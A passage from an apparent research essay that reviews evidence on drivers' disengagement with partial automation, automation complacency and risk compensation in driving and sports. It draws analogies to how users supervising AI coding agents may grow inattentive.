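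Adaptive cruise control alone had a weaker effect. The Volvo drivers were no more disengaged with it than when driving manually. *Behavior change over time when driving with adaptive cruise control* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2022), another analysis of ten drivers, found that overall disengagement increased more with cruise control than without it, but phone handling and hands-free driving increased only in manual driving. One plausible reason for the difference between the systems is that drivers using only cruise control still have to steer, so they have to keep looking at the road.

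### Two more groups of drivers

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) compared the original ten drivers (group A) with two new groups of ten and nine. This time, eating, grooming and handling objects also counted as distractions. The table shows the share of highway driving time that drivers spent distracted in the first and second halves of the four weeks.

| Group | Hours analysed with Pilot Assist | Time distracted with Pilot Assist | Time distracted when driving manually |
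|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1.6, then 1.0 | 5.7%, then 18.8% | 12.1%, then 16.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 2.4, then 0.6 | 7.4%, then 24.7% | 12.8%, then 9.6% |
| C (9 drivers) | 18.0, then 7.9 | 31.8%, then 33.7% | 15.2%, then 18.7% |

Distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled in groups A and B, but the evidence for this is thin. In the second half, those 20 people together produced about an hour and a half of usable video with Pilot Assist on. They were distracted for roughly 20 minutes of it, so a few long meals while driving could have changed the result substantially. After statistical adjustment, group A's odds of distraction rose by a factor of 3.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.96 to 11.2, so chance could explain the increase. Group B's odds rose by a factor of 4.4, with an interval from 1.2 to 15.8.

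Some drivers also tried Pilot Assist cautiously and then stopped using it. Reagan and colleagues think their dropping out probably exaggerated the change in the original trial, because the more relaxed drivers kept using the system. Dropout may have inflated the rise in auto-approval among Claude Code users in the same way.

Drivers in group C were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist in both halves, roughly twice as much as when they drove manually. Unlike groups A and B, they were recruited for their highway mileage. Their training emphasised the system's benefits, while the training for groups A and B emphasised its limits. Their cars also had updated software, which steered more continuously and gave more urgent warnings.

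Group C may have relaxed sooner. In the first two weeks, its average member used Pilot Assist for two hours in the analysed video, compared with about ten minutes in group A. A comparison of two fortnights wouldn't show a change that happened within the first few days. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) similarly suggests that people who drive a lot on roads where the system works well may become distracted more quickly. However, nobody has checked this day by day, and group C may have been unusually distractible from the beginning.

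### Getting used to the car

Drivers may also relax because they are used to a car that was once unfamiliar, whether or not it has automation. AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (2023) followed 30 people new to partial automation for six to eight weeks. Over time they did more things unrelated to driving, but the increase was not clearly different with automation on or off. Group C's distraction in manual driving also rose.

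Other results from the AAA Foundation study do point to the automation. As drivers gained experience, the system had to warn them more often, and they said they felt more comfortable leaving it unmonitored. In a separate road test, people at first seemed to pay more attention with automation than without it. After six weeks of practice, their attention with automation had fallen, but only on the easier stretch of highway.

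A more recent study that observed people in ordinary driving, *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?* (Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, 2026), also found that drivers tended to shift their attention away from driving when partial automation was on. But people new to the technology took longer over tasks on the car's central console than experienced users did, so experience doesn't make every kind of distraction worse. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, describe a general lack of studies that systematically track change over time.

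### Learning to satisfy the warning system

Many cars with partial automation try to detect whether the driver is paying attention. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied how 14 people responded to such a system during their first month with Tesla's Autopilot. The 2020 cars inferred attention from slight turns of the steering wheel. If the system detected none for a while, it displayed a reminder. If the driver still didn't respond, it added sounds, then slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

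In 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 alerts, 98% of which did not escalate beyond the initial reminder. From the first week to the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles. Drivers had at least one hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of the alerts in the first week, but only 43% in the fourth. They also became quicker to let go of the wheel after an alert ended.

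Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned how long they could do something else before the warnings became unpleasant. They took more frequent but shorter breaks from driving. That may be an improvement, because long lapses of attention are more dangerous than short ones. But IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) points out that short lapses could become so frequent that paying attention between them does little good.

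Drivers may have come to treat the warnings as a formality because about half of the initial reminders appeared when they already had a hand on the wheel, and a small nudge of the wheel was enough to dismiss them. Similarly, someone can approve an AI agent's permission prompt without reading it, even though approval is supposed to show attention.

Warnings still had some effect on the most inattentive drivers. The system locked out four of the 14 drivers a total of 16 times, with nine lockouts in the first week and only one in the fourth. But one driver accounted for 12 of the 16, and so largely determined that trend. The study also examined behaviour only around the alerts, so it can't show how attention changed over whole trips.

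Factors other than familiarity also influence how much people trust these systems. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey of about 600 regular users. It found that 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users. Product design and marketing probably contributed to the gap, though the owners also differed in age and sex. Many respondents had at some point had to take over suddenly when the automation did something unexpected, so people can be confident in a system even when their experience with it has not been trouble-free.

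### Experiments on automation complacency

Automation complacency would explain much of this poor monitoring. The classic evidence comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), which reports two experiments with a total of 40 people using a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants kept a moving target centred and managed the fuel by hand, while the computer monitored a set of gauges and corrected malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch any malfunction the computer missed.

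For some participants, the computer caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, while for others its performance alternated between good and poor every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were substantially worse than the others at detecting malfunctions the computer missed.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) is an earlier report on an experiment of this design. The 24 participants faced 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block, of which the computer caught 14 when its reliability was high and nine when it was low. After the fourth block, people with the alternating system were catching more than 80% of the malfunctions the computer missed, while the detection rate of those with a constant system stayed low. When the researchers turned off the automatic detection for the final 20 minutes, the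 constant-system group improved but never caught up with the alternating group.

Whether the constant system caught 14 malfunctions or nine made no detectable difference. The result therefore seems to come from the system behaving the same way all the time rather than from how rarely it failed, though an experiment this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

Even the better constant system was far from incident-free, since it missed two malfunctions every ten minutes. But any malfunction that the participant also missed disappeared after ten seconds, so participants who weren't looking could have believed the system was doing better than it was, much like a programmer who overlooks an agent's mistakes.

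Complacency is a disputed explanation because the word suggests a smug attitude, whereas the experiments measured missed malfunctions. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves wrote in 1992 that the term remained poorly defined. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki later argued that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency, since even someone who divides their attention perfectly between several tasks will miss some failures. To prove complacency, researchers would have to show that people looked less often than they should have.

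The experiments are consistent with that objection. Participants were told to concentrate on the other two tasks, and when monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the system's reliability varied. The AAA Foundation study also found, unexpectedly, that trust in the automation did not appear to influence how attentive drivers were. So people may miss failures mainly because they are busy with something else and have no reason to check a system that seems steady.

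### Did the distraction cause crashes?

Crash records show no clear benefit from partial automation, but they don't show that it causes harm either. IIHS (2024) compared police-reported crashes of older Nissan and BMW vehicles with and without various driver-assistance systems. The Nissan results looked encouraging at first. Compared with cars that had no crash-avoidance features, front-to-rear crash rates were 54% lower in cars with automatic emergency braking, collision warning and adaptive cruise control, and 62% lower in cars that also had partial automation.

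However, the apparent benefit was just as large on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to switch the system on. It was also greatest in the dark, and the cars with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights, which may explain part of the difference. For the BMWs, partial automation had no significant effect on the rate of lane-departure crashes.

These comparisons can't show what happens while the automation is running, because the records list only which systems a car had. Most drivers use partial automation only occasionally. If it were on for a tenth of a car's miles, and those miles were otherwise as dangerous as the rest, doubling the crash rate on those miles would raise the car's total crashes by only 10%, and halving it would lower the total by 5%. Differences between cars and their owners could easily hide effects of that size. The vehicles were also five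 to 11 years old, so newer systems may perform better.

The lack of a clear benefit has at least two possible explanations. Partial automation may prevent few crashes, or it may prevent some while distraction causes others, a possibility that also arises with seat belts and better brakes. Reagan and colleagues argue that, all else being equal, distraction should be less dangerous with automation than without it, but that drivers may cancel the gain by being distracted more often.

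Evidence from individual crashes is more worrying but harder to generalise. According to IIHS, investigators identified driver disengagement as a major factor in every fatal partial-automation crash whose investigation it had seen. But investigators study only trips that ended in a crash, so they can't tell how many equally distracted drivers got home safely. Ordinary police reports, by contrast, can miss distraction. IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) found from phone data that drivers were using their phones shortly before 7% of single-vehicle crashes, while police had recorded phone use in less than 1%. That study covered driving in general, but it suggests that records could also miss much of the harm from distraction in automated cars.

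### How supervising an agent differs

Agent users may find it harder to stay attentive than drivers do, because people often use agents so that they can work on something else, while drivers are supposed to do nothing but supervise the car. In the simulator experiments, participants missed failures mainly when they had other tasks.

Agent users usually have more time to react than drivers do, though. Tesla drivers whose hands were off the wheel took an average of 2.6 seconds to put one back after an alert began. At 62 miles an hour, the average speed in the Volvo trials, a car travels about 70 metres in that time. A programmer who looks away while an agent edits a file can usually read the change an hour later and undo it. Driver distraction is therefore a poor guide to the harm an inattentive programmer will suffer, except when the agent does something irreversible.

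Drivers also risk their own lives, so they have a strong reason to pay attention. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), a simulator study of more advanced automation, found that people monitored the car more when the driving was riskier. Most mistakes by a coding agent can't injure its user, and some of the damage falls on colleagues or customers. If fear for their own safety doesn't keep drivers watching the road, the risk of losing someone else's data may be even less likely to keep a programmer watching an agent.

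## Do road users take more risks when cars are made safer?

Some road users take more risks when cars are made safer, but usually not enough to cancel the benefit. Some drivers with better brakes have responded by driving faster or closer to the car in front. Seat belt laws have saved lives, and the better studies find little sign that they made driving more dangerous.

Risk compensation, the idea that people respond to safety improvements by taking more risks, dates back to at least 1938. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (Evans, 1991) quotes Gibson and Crooks, who wrote that year that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because drivers would soon learn how quickly they could now stop and would leave only the same relative margin as before. In 1949 Smeed agreed that there would nearly always be some tendency of this sort, but saw no reason why it should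 always leave the number of accidents exactly unchanged. Researchers have disagreed about the size of the effect ever since.

### Trading safety for speed, or restoring a target

In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* and a journal article, both from 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman treated safety as one of several things drivers want, along with arriving sooner and perhaps enjoying the drive. If a padded dashboard makes crashes less deadly, driving fast becomes less dangerous, so drivers speed up. They normally end up safer than they were, but less safe than the engineers had predicted. The theory doesn't predict how much of the safety benefit drivers will give up, as Vrolix (2006) points out in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*.

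The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a much stronger claim in 1982, which he called risk homeostasis. He argued that people compare the risk they perceive with a target level they are willing to accept, and change their behaviour to remove any difference. When a car becomes safer, the perceived risk drops below the target, and the driver speeds up or pays less attention until the two match again. On this theory, protection brings no lasting gain in safety unless it also changes the target. Wilde suggested lowering the target by rewarding safe driving and crash-free records and punishing unsafe driving and crashes.

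People can also compensate by taking more care when they lose protection. On Econlib, the economist David Henderson describes letting his young daughter unbuckle her seat belt to fetch a book from the back of the car. He slowed from at least 65 miles an hour to 55 and watched the road more closely until she was done. Henderson also argues that faster driving is a benefit because it saves time. A driver who trades some added safety for a shorter trip may be making a reasonable choice, though pedestrians don't benefit from the time saved.

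### Calculating the offset

The offset is the share of a safety measure's direct benefit that riskier behaviour takes away:

offset = 1 − (actual fall in deaths ÷ fall expected if nobody changed their behaviour)

If a device cuts deaths per crash by 40% but drivers who have it crash 10% more often, deaths fall by 34%, because 0.60 × 1.10 = 0.66. The extra crashes offset 15% of the device's expected benefit (1 − 34/40). Crashes would have to rise by 67% to cancel the benefit completely.

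The offset also depends on whose deaths are included. Suppose 100 car occupants and 20 pedestrians died each year before the device was introduced. If behaviour didn't change, occupant deaths would fall to 60 and the total would fall from 120 to 80. With 10% more crashes, 66 occupants and 22 pedestrians die, so the total falls by 32 instead of 40, an offset of 20%. Researchers often look at pedestrians and cyclists because seat belts and padded dashboards don't directly protect them. If more of them die after such a measure, riskier driving is one possible reason.

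Evans uses an equivalent formula to sort changes in traffic safety by their results.

| Offset | Effect on safety | Example from Evans |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0% | Better than expected | Possibly the US speed limit of 1974, since crash rates also fell on roads it did not affect |
| About 0% | As expected | Seat belt laws |
| Between 0% and 100% | Better, but less than expected | Studded tyres: Swedish drivers took a curve faster with them but still had a wider safety margin |
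| About 100% | No change | Compulsory vehicle inspections |
| Above 100% | Worse than before | Painted pedestrian crossings |

A five-year American study compared 400 painted crossings with 400 unpainted ones. Cars hit about twice as many pedestrians at the painted crossings, after adjusting for how many people used each crossing. Evans suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers any more careful.

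These figures measure how far safety fell short of what was expected, and riskier behaviour is only one possible cause. Vehicle inspections, for instance, might do little because they rarely find the faults that cause crashes. Evans therefore objects to calling every such result risk compensation, because the term implies a cause that hasn't been established.

Evans and Herman used an experiment to separate drivers' behaviour from other causes. Drivers waited in a stationary car on a private road and judged the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming car. The researchers varied the waiting car's acceleration. Better acceleration gave drivers an extra half second of safety margin, but they used up 0.37 seconds (74%) of it by accepting smaller gaps.

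### Peltzman's test on American cars

In the 1960s the US government began to require safety features in new cars, including seat belts, steering columns that absorb energy in a crash, stronger windscreens and dual braking systems. Peltzman used national accident data from 1947 to 1972 to test whether these rules had saved lives. He estimated how the death rate had depended on six factors before regulation: alcohol, the share of young people, speed, the cost of accidents, income and a trend over time. He then used these estimates to project the death rate for the years after regulation, and compared the projection with the actual rate.

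Peltzman found no reduction in road deaths overall. Fewer people died inside cars than his projection implied, but more pedestrians were killed, and accidents that damaged property also increased. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, a later interview, Peltzman and Strong describe how the result came about. Peltzman had asked a research assistant to estimate what the death rate would have been without seat belts, and the assistant could find no benefit from them. Peltzman and the assistant looked further only after this, and concluded that drivers had changed their behaviour.

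The projection was weakly supported because it fitted six factors to only about 20 yearly figures from before regulation. With so little data, a small change in the choice of factors can change the forecast a great deal. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* describes an attempt to rebuild his equations, which proved unstable and so useless for prediction. It also found that his comparison across places and his comparison over time gave different results about which factors mattered.

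In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) rejected Peltzman's assumptions, model and choice of data. Robertson argued that evidence Peltzman had left out showed that the standards reduced deaths, and that nothing supported Peltzman's account of how drivers behave. Evans also doubts that drivers weigh minutes against danger in this way. A drunk driver, for example, is unlikely to be speeding to get home three minutes earlier. Economists could reply that people can act as if they were weighing time against danger without doing so consciously, but the forecast would still be wrong.

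In 1984, Crandall and Graham repeated Peltzman's analysis with data up to 1981 and more factors, such as the weight of cars and the share of driving on rural roads. According to Vrolix, they found signs that compensation had raised deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but by far less than the number of lives saved inside cars. This result is consistent with Peltzman's theory but contradicts his original finding of no benefit.

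### Anti-lock brakes on Munich taxis

Anti-lock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer. They performed well on test tracks, and one forecast for Germany was that severe crashes would fall by 10% to 15% if every car had them. *Improved safety through improved technical measures?* (Aschenbrenner and Biehl, 1994) tested Wilde's prediction that drivers would cancel the safety gain by taking more risks.

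Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to otherwise identical cars with or without anti-lock brakes. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving behaviour in 1985 and 1986. Random assignment matters because people who choose a safety feature may differ from those who don't. German insurance data showed more crashes among cars with anti-lock brakes, possibly because riskier drivers were buying them.

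Taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than taxis without them, though the difference could be due to chance. Drivers with anti-lock brakes went faster, took corners more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and caused more situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. In a further year of accident records, the two groups had similar numbers of accidents overall, but the taxis with anti-lock brakes had more on slippery roads. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated for the brakes, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

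This is good evidence that the drivers compensated, but weaker evidence that they cancelled the whole benefit. If the brakes reduced accidents by only 10% to 15%, a single taxi fleet might have too few accidents to show it. Evans reports that the crashes the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented, so the brakes may have reduced harm even though the number of crashes stayed the same.

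A study in Oslo found that taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes followed the car ahead at a gap of 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without, although it did not assign the brakes at random. Taxi drivers are also unusual because they spend all day in the car, which gives them plenty of time to learn what the brakes can do, and because they can earn more from quicker trips.

Ordinary American drivers did not respond the same way. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, lent people instrumented cars for two months, one month with anti-lock brakes working and one without. Anti-lock brakes made no significant difference to speed, acceleration, following distance or overtaking. The researchers had only six cars and could have missed a small effect, but they detected the expected differences between younger and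 older drivers.

Differences in what drivers knew about the brakes could explain some of the disagreement. In an earlier Canadian experiment on a test track, people who had been shown what anti-lock brakes could do drove faster and braked harder than people who hadn't. But in a 1998 US government telephone survey, many drivers did not know what the brakes did or whether their own car had them. Someone who rarely brakes hard could also drive for a month without feeling any difference.

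Early crash statistics suggested that an increase in some types of crash completely offset the benefit of anti-lock brakes. One US analysis found that the brakes cut involvement in fatal collisions between vehicles on wet roads by 24%, but that fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road rose by 28%. Drivers may have taken more risks because they felt safer, or the brakes may have confused them. Drivers often misunderstood what they felt through the pedal when the system switched on, and some reacted dangerously. A later analysis that included more cars found fewer run-off-road crashes with anti-lock brakes. The early lack of benefit may therefore have had little to do with drivers choosing to take more risks.

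### Seat belt laws

If a seat belt law saves fewer lives than its supporters promised, that is not, by itself, evidence that drivers took more risks. Wearing a belt cuts a driver's chance of dying in a crash by 40% to 50%, but a law requiring belts has a much smaller effect because some people already wear them and others ignore the law. Suppose belts prevent 45% of deaths and a law raises their use from 40% to 55% of drivers. Deaths would fall by only about 8%, even if nobody drove differently. The most dangerous drivers may also be the least likely to start wearing belts, which would make the law's effect smaller still.

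Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, tested whether people compensate for wearing seat belts by driving more dangerously. If they do, more pedestrians and others outside cars should die as belt use rises. Cohen and Einav used yearly data on actual belt use in every US state and the District of Columbia, and allowed for the possibility that people buckle up because the roads have become more dangerous. They found that belt use reduced total deaths, though by less than the US road safety agency had estimated, and found no significant support for compensation.

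Their main result has held up well. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* reports a successful replication of their estimate that the laws reduced deaths among people in cars by 4% to 6%, then adds 22 years of data. FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, puts the updated figure at 5% to 9% for laws that let police stop a car just because someone isn't wearing a belt.

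Finding no significant compensation doesn't rule out a small amount. But *Risk compensation or risk reduction* (2007), which used state data from 1985 to 2002, found that people outside cars also became safer as belt use rose. Evans suggests that one possible reason is that fastening the belt reminds drivers they could crash.

Some earlier studies suggest that drivers do compensate for safer cars by taking more risks. After Britain made seat belts compulsory in 1983, Harvey and Durbin estimated that casualties among car drivers had fallen by 23%, while deaths had risen by 8% among pedestrians and 13% among cyclists. They were cautious about the cause, because comparing one country before and after a law can't easily separate the law's effects from those of other changes at the time. Evans and Graham (a different Evans) found a similar pattern in American states with weaker enforcement, although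 deaths inside cars still fell. Vrolix describes many more studies that favour compensation, but she collected them in a part of her review devoted to such studies, so their number is a poor guide to the overall balance of evidence.

Experiments on individual drivers have also had mixed results. In a Dutch study by Janssen, people who didn't normally wear seat belts drove faster on a motorway when they had to wear one, and in a follow-up they also tended to drive closer to other cars. In another experiment, people who first drove a go-kart without a belt went faster after putting one on. Evans cites a test-track study in which putting on or taking off a belt made no consistent difference to speed. Belts could modestly increase risk-taking among new wearers without the effect being large enough to show up in national death rates.

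### Hedlund's four conditions

The effect seems to depend on the safety measure and on the person using it. In a lecture published in 2000, the injury-prevention researcher James Hedlund reviewed the evidence on both sides. Vrolix summarises his four conditions for compensation:

- The user notices the measure. Drivers can feel better brakes, but few know about the beams that strengthen their car's doors. Evans knew of no invisible safety measure that had produced a measurable response.
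- The measure affects the user, either by changing how the activity feels or by making it seem less dangerous.
- The user has a motive to change. A taxi driver can earn more by driving faster, whereas someone out for a relaxed drive may have no use for extra speed.
- The user has enough control to change. Drivers usually do, because police can't enforce every speed limit.

The conditions help explain why brakes seem to cause more compensation than belts. A driver feels the brakes at every stop, while a belt matters only in a crash. Several researchers have found more compensation for measures that prevent crashes than for measures that make them less harmful. Airbags, which also make crashes less harmful, fit this pattern less well. One early study found that insurance claims for injuries rose, relative to other cars, in 16 of 21 models after airbags became standard. A larger analysis found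 a rise in two of the four periods it covered and no effect in the others.

Hedlund's conditions are more useful for ruling compensation out than for predicting its size. There is little reason to expect drivers to respond to a measure they can't notice, but even when all four conditions hold, the offset could be 5% or 75%. Hedlund also drew the conditions from existing research, so their fit with older studies isn't an independent test.

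### Can risk homeostasis survive the falling death rate?

*Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety* (Wilde, Robertson and Pless, 2002) sets out the arguments for and against Wilde's theory. His favourite example was Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at first, though many had expected more accidents, and then returned to their earlier level within about a year. Wilde argues that the switch made driving feel more dangerous than people were willing to accept, so they took great care until they discovered that the danger was smaller than they had thought.

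The Swedish case fits the theory but can also be explained without it. Drivers who are more careful when the road feels strange, and relax as it becomes familiar, would behave the same way without having a fixed target for risk.

Pless and other opponents of the theory mainly cite the long fall in deaths from injuries, which should not have happened if people always restored the old level of risk. Evans reports that Americans were more than ten times as likely to die per mile travelled in 1921 as in 1988. The theory also implies that people will make up for lost protection by taking more care. But when some US states repealed their motorcycle helmet laws, deaths rose about as much as one would expect if riders had not changed their behaviour.

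Wilde replied that the relevant measure is deaths per head of population, which in North America was about the same in 1996 as in 1923. People had responded to safer travel by travelling much further. Deaths per head is a fair measure of total harm, but two similar figures 73 years apart don't show that anything held the rate steady in between. Wilde also allowed the rate to change temporarily while people adjust, and lastingly when their target level of risk changes. Since he gave no way to measure the target separately from the accidents, almost any trend in deaths could be made to fit the theory. Evans grew impatient with this and compared continued debate about the theory to a debate about whether the earth is flat.

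John Adams, another defender, argued that safety measures can move risk from drivers to other people. He compared British vehicles covered by the seat belt law with exempt ones and found that the covered vehicles became involved in a larger share of fatal crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. Shannon and Szatmari showed that differences in distance travelled explained part of this. Dulisse then argued that both analyses had underestimated the effect, and put the increase in injured pedestrians and cyclists at 7% to 13%. If Dulisse is right, the harm to people outside cars is serious but still less than the full offset Wilde predicted.

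Defenders also have some laboratory evidence. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes et al. found that drivers in a simulator more than made up for a change in risk on certain behaviours. Hoyes et al. suggest that people don't fully compensate elsewhere because they lack the means to restore the old level of risk. This is possible, but nobody can be hurt in a simulator, so people may be more willing to take risks there than on the road.

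There is good evidence that some drivers respond to some safety measures by taking more risks, which offsets part of the safety gain. This is especially likely when drivers can feel the added safety and benefit from taking more risks. Other measures produce little or no such response, and there is no good evidence that drivers generally offset the whole gain.

### What does this imply for a clean record?

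The road studies support the claim about AI agents only indirectly, because they change the protection and hold experience roughly constant, while a clean record adds experience without changing the protection. A clean record would lead to more risk in the way that better brakes can only if it made the agent seem safer and the user responded by taking more chances. The brake studies provide some evidence that people respond this way to feeling safer, at least among people with a reason to hurry. They don't test whether a clean record makes people feel safer, since drivers learn something definite about new brakes by trying them out but learn very little from not having crashed. Evans notes that crashes are so rare that a driver's past record is a poor guide to the future, and that most people with many crashes in one period have an average number in the next.

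Sweden's switch to driving on the right is a closer parallel to AI agent use, because drivers relaxed without receiving any new protection. Most of them presumably got through the first year without a serious crash and concluded that driving on the right was safer than they had feared. But they had started out unusually careful, and the accident rate returned to its old level without settling above it. New users who approve each command individually may also start out unusually careful, so some of their later relaxation could be the end of a cautious trial period.

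## Do athletes take more risks when they are better protected or more experienced?

Some athletes probably take more risks when they are better protected, but most studies of helmets on cyclists and skiers have found little sign of it. Research on experience is more relevant to how people respond to a record without incidents. Its best-known finding is that skiers accept more avalanche danger on slopes they know, but this is based only on accident records.

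### Cycling helmets

The most widely reported evidence that helmets make people take more risks comes from a computer game rather than from cycling. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, told 80 adults that they were taking part in an eye-tracking study. They randomly assigned about half to wear the eye tracker on a bicycle helmet and the rest to wear it on a baseball cap. All the participants then played a game in which each press of a button inflated a balloon and added to their winnings. The balloon burst at a random point between the first press and the 128th, and players lost any winnings they had not yet banked.

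On balloons that didn't burst, the helmet group averaged 40.4 presses and the cap group 31.1. A helmet offers no protection against losing pretend money, so Gamble and Walker suggest that wearing one unconsciously brings safety to mind and makes people more willing to take risks of any kind. The extra risk brought the helmet group closer to the best strategy, which is to stop at about 64 presses if each press earns the same amount.

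Radun and Lajunen point out in *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect* that the experimenters knew the purpose of the study and fitted the headgear themselves, so they could have influenced participants unintentionally. The helmet group also scored higher on a thrill-seeking questionnaire, and by a wider margin than in the game. That is suspicious because the questionnaire measures a personality trait, which a few minutes in a helmet shouldn't change much.

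A later experiment, *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control* (Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues, 2019), did not reproduce the result. It used a different game, in which 40 people chose between gambles with the same average payoff but different levels of risk. The helmet group did not take more risks overall or score higher on thrill-seeking. But with only 20 people in each group, the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one.

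Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2019), in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, reviewed 23 studies. Eighteen did not support risk compensation, three had mixed results, and two, both from Walker's laboratory, supported it. One of those two was the balloon experiment. The other measured how closely drivers overtook Walker on his bicycle, so it tested drivers' behaviour rather than cyclists'. In ten of the 23 studies, helmet wearers behaved more safely than other cyclists.

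The case against risk compensation is weaker than the count of 18 to two suggests. Most of the studies compared people who chose to wear helmets with people who didn't, and careful people may be more likely to wear them. In an Australian study of 6,745 cyclists injured in collisions with motor vehicles, for example, those without helmets were more likely to have been drinking or to have disobeyed a traffic signal. Such differences could hide a modest increase in risk-taking caused by the helmet itself.

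Only three studies, all Norwegian, measured the same cyclists with and without a helmet. In two of them, people who normally wore a helmet rode more slowly without it, while people who didn't normally wear one rode at the same speed either way. Esmaeilikia and colleagues treat this as evidence against risk compensation, because starting to wear a helmet made nobody faster. But slowing down without a helmet is also a form of compensation, unless the riders were just uneasy without their usual equipment. In the third study, people who didn't normally wear a helmet had time to get used to one, and taking it off still didn't slow them down.

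Any extra risk-taking may also be too small for behaviour studies of this kind to detect. John Adams and Mayer Hillman argued this in 2001, in an exchange in *Injury Prevention* with Thompson, Thompson and Rivara, whose review had found that helmets protect the head in a crash. Thompson and colleagues argued that cyclists would have to take four times as much risk to cancel the benefit, which they thought unlikely. Adams and Hillman accepted that helmets help in a crash, but replied that cycling meets all four of Hedlund's conditions for compensation. They admitted there was little evidence about helmets in particular. Britain had one cycling death for every 25 million kilometres ridden, so even a complete offset might require only one extra fatal mistake in many millions of kilometres, which no one watching cyclists would notice.

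They are right about watching individual cyclists. But a fourfold rise in serious crashes among helmet wearers would be hard to miss in hospital records, so riskier riding is unlikely to offset all of a helmet's protection, though a small offset could easily go unnoticed.

Adams and Hillman also quoted Hedlund as saying that some ice hockey and American football players responded to compulsory protective equipment by playing more violently within the rules. In some cases the sport then tightened its rules. A player can win by hitting harder, whereas someone cycling to work gains little from riding dangerously. This contrast fits Hedlund's view that people need a motive to compensate for added protection.

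### Ski helmets

*Are Risk-Taking and Ski Helmet Use Associated with an ACL Injury* cites a study in which helmet use among skiers rose from 8% to 84% between the winters of 1995–96 and 2011–12, while the rate of head injuries fell by 62%. Other changes on the slopes may have contributed to this decline, but it would have been smaller if skiers in helmets had begun to crash much more often. An analysis of 12 studies, reported by Medical Xpress (2010), found that helmets cut the risk of head injury by 35%.

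GearJunkie reports that the injury researcher Jasper Shealy found, however, that the death rate at resorts stayed at around 0.7 per million visits as helmets spread. Either faster skiing or the limits of the helmets could explain this. Shealy and Ettlinger note that a standard American test for ski helmets uses a speed of 22.6 km/h, about half the speed at which they found people skiing.

They also found that people in helmets went faster, at an average of 45.8 km/h compared with 41.0. Brunner, Ruedl and colleagues measured the speed of 416 skiers with a radar gun for *Factors Associated with the Perception of Speed among Recreational Skiers* (2015) and found a smaller gap, 49.3 km/h compared with 46.8. After they allowed for sex, skill and other factors, the gap could have been due to chance. Scott, Buller and colleagues interviewed 1,779 skiers and snowboarders for *Testing the risk compensation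 hypothesis for safety helmets in alpine skiing* (2007), and helmet wearers reported going more slowly than others did. Radar is more reliable than memory, since Shealy and Ettlinger found that fast skiers tend to underestimate their speed. But none of the three studies timed the same person with and without a helmet, and people who ski fast have more reason to buy one.

Hospital data can mislead for a similar reason. PlanetSKI's *Helmets Can Increase Risk of Serious Injury* (2019) reports that helmeted patients at a major trauma centre were more likely to have severe injuries, and more often had hit a fixed object. They may have skied more recklessly. Alternatively, helmets may have kept people with milder head injuries out of the trauma centre, so that the helmeted patients who arrived had been in worse crashes. *An evidence-based review* (Haider, Saleem and colleagues, 2012) concluded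 that ski helmets clearly reduce head injuries and do not seem to increase risk-taking.

### Skydivers and the automatic parachute opener

In 1991 a German company introduced the Cypres, a device that opens a skydiver's reserve parachute if they are still falling fast at a preset height. Napier, Findley and Self, in *Risk Homeostasis*, argue that as the device spread in the United States, deaths moved from one cause to another while the total stayed about the same. That pattern would fit risk homeostasis, the theory that people restore a fixed level of risk. The totals below are sums of their yearly figures.

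| | 1991–1994 | 1995–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Cypres devices in use at the end of the period | 6,490 | 21,700 |
| Deaths with no parachute opened, or opened too late | 40 | 14 |
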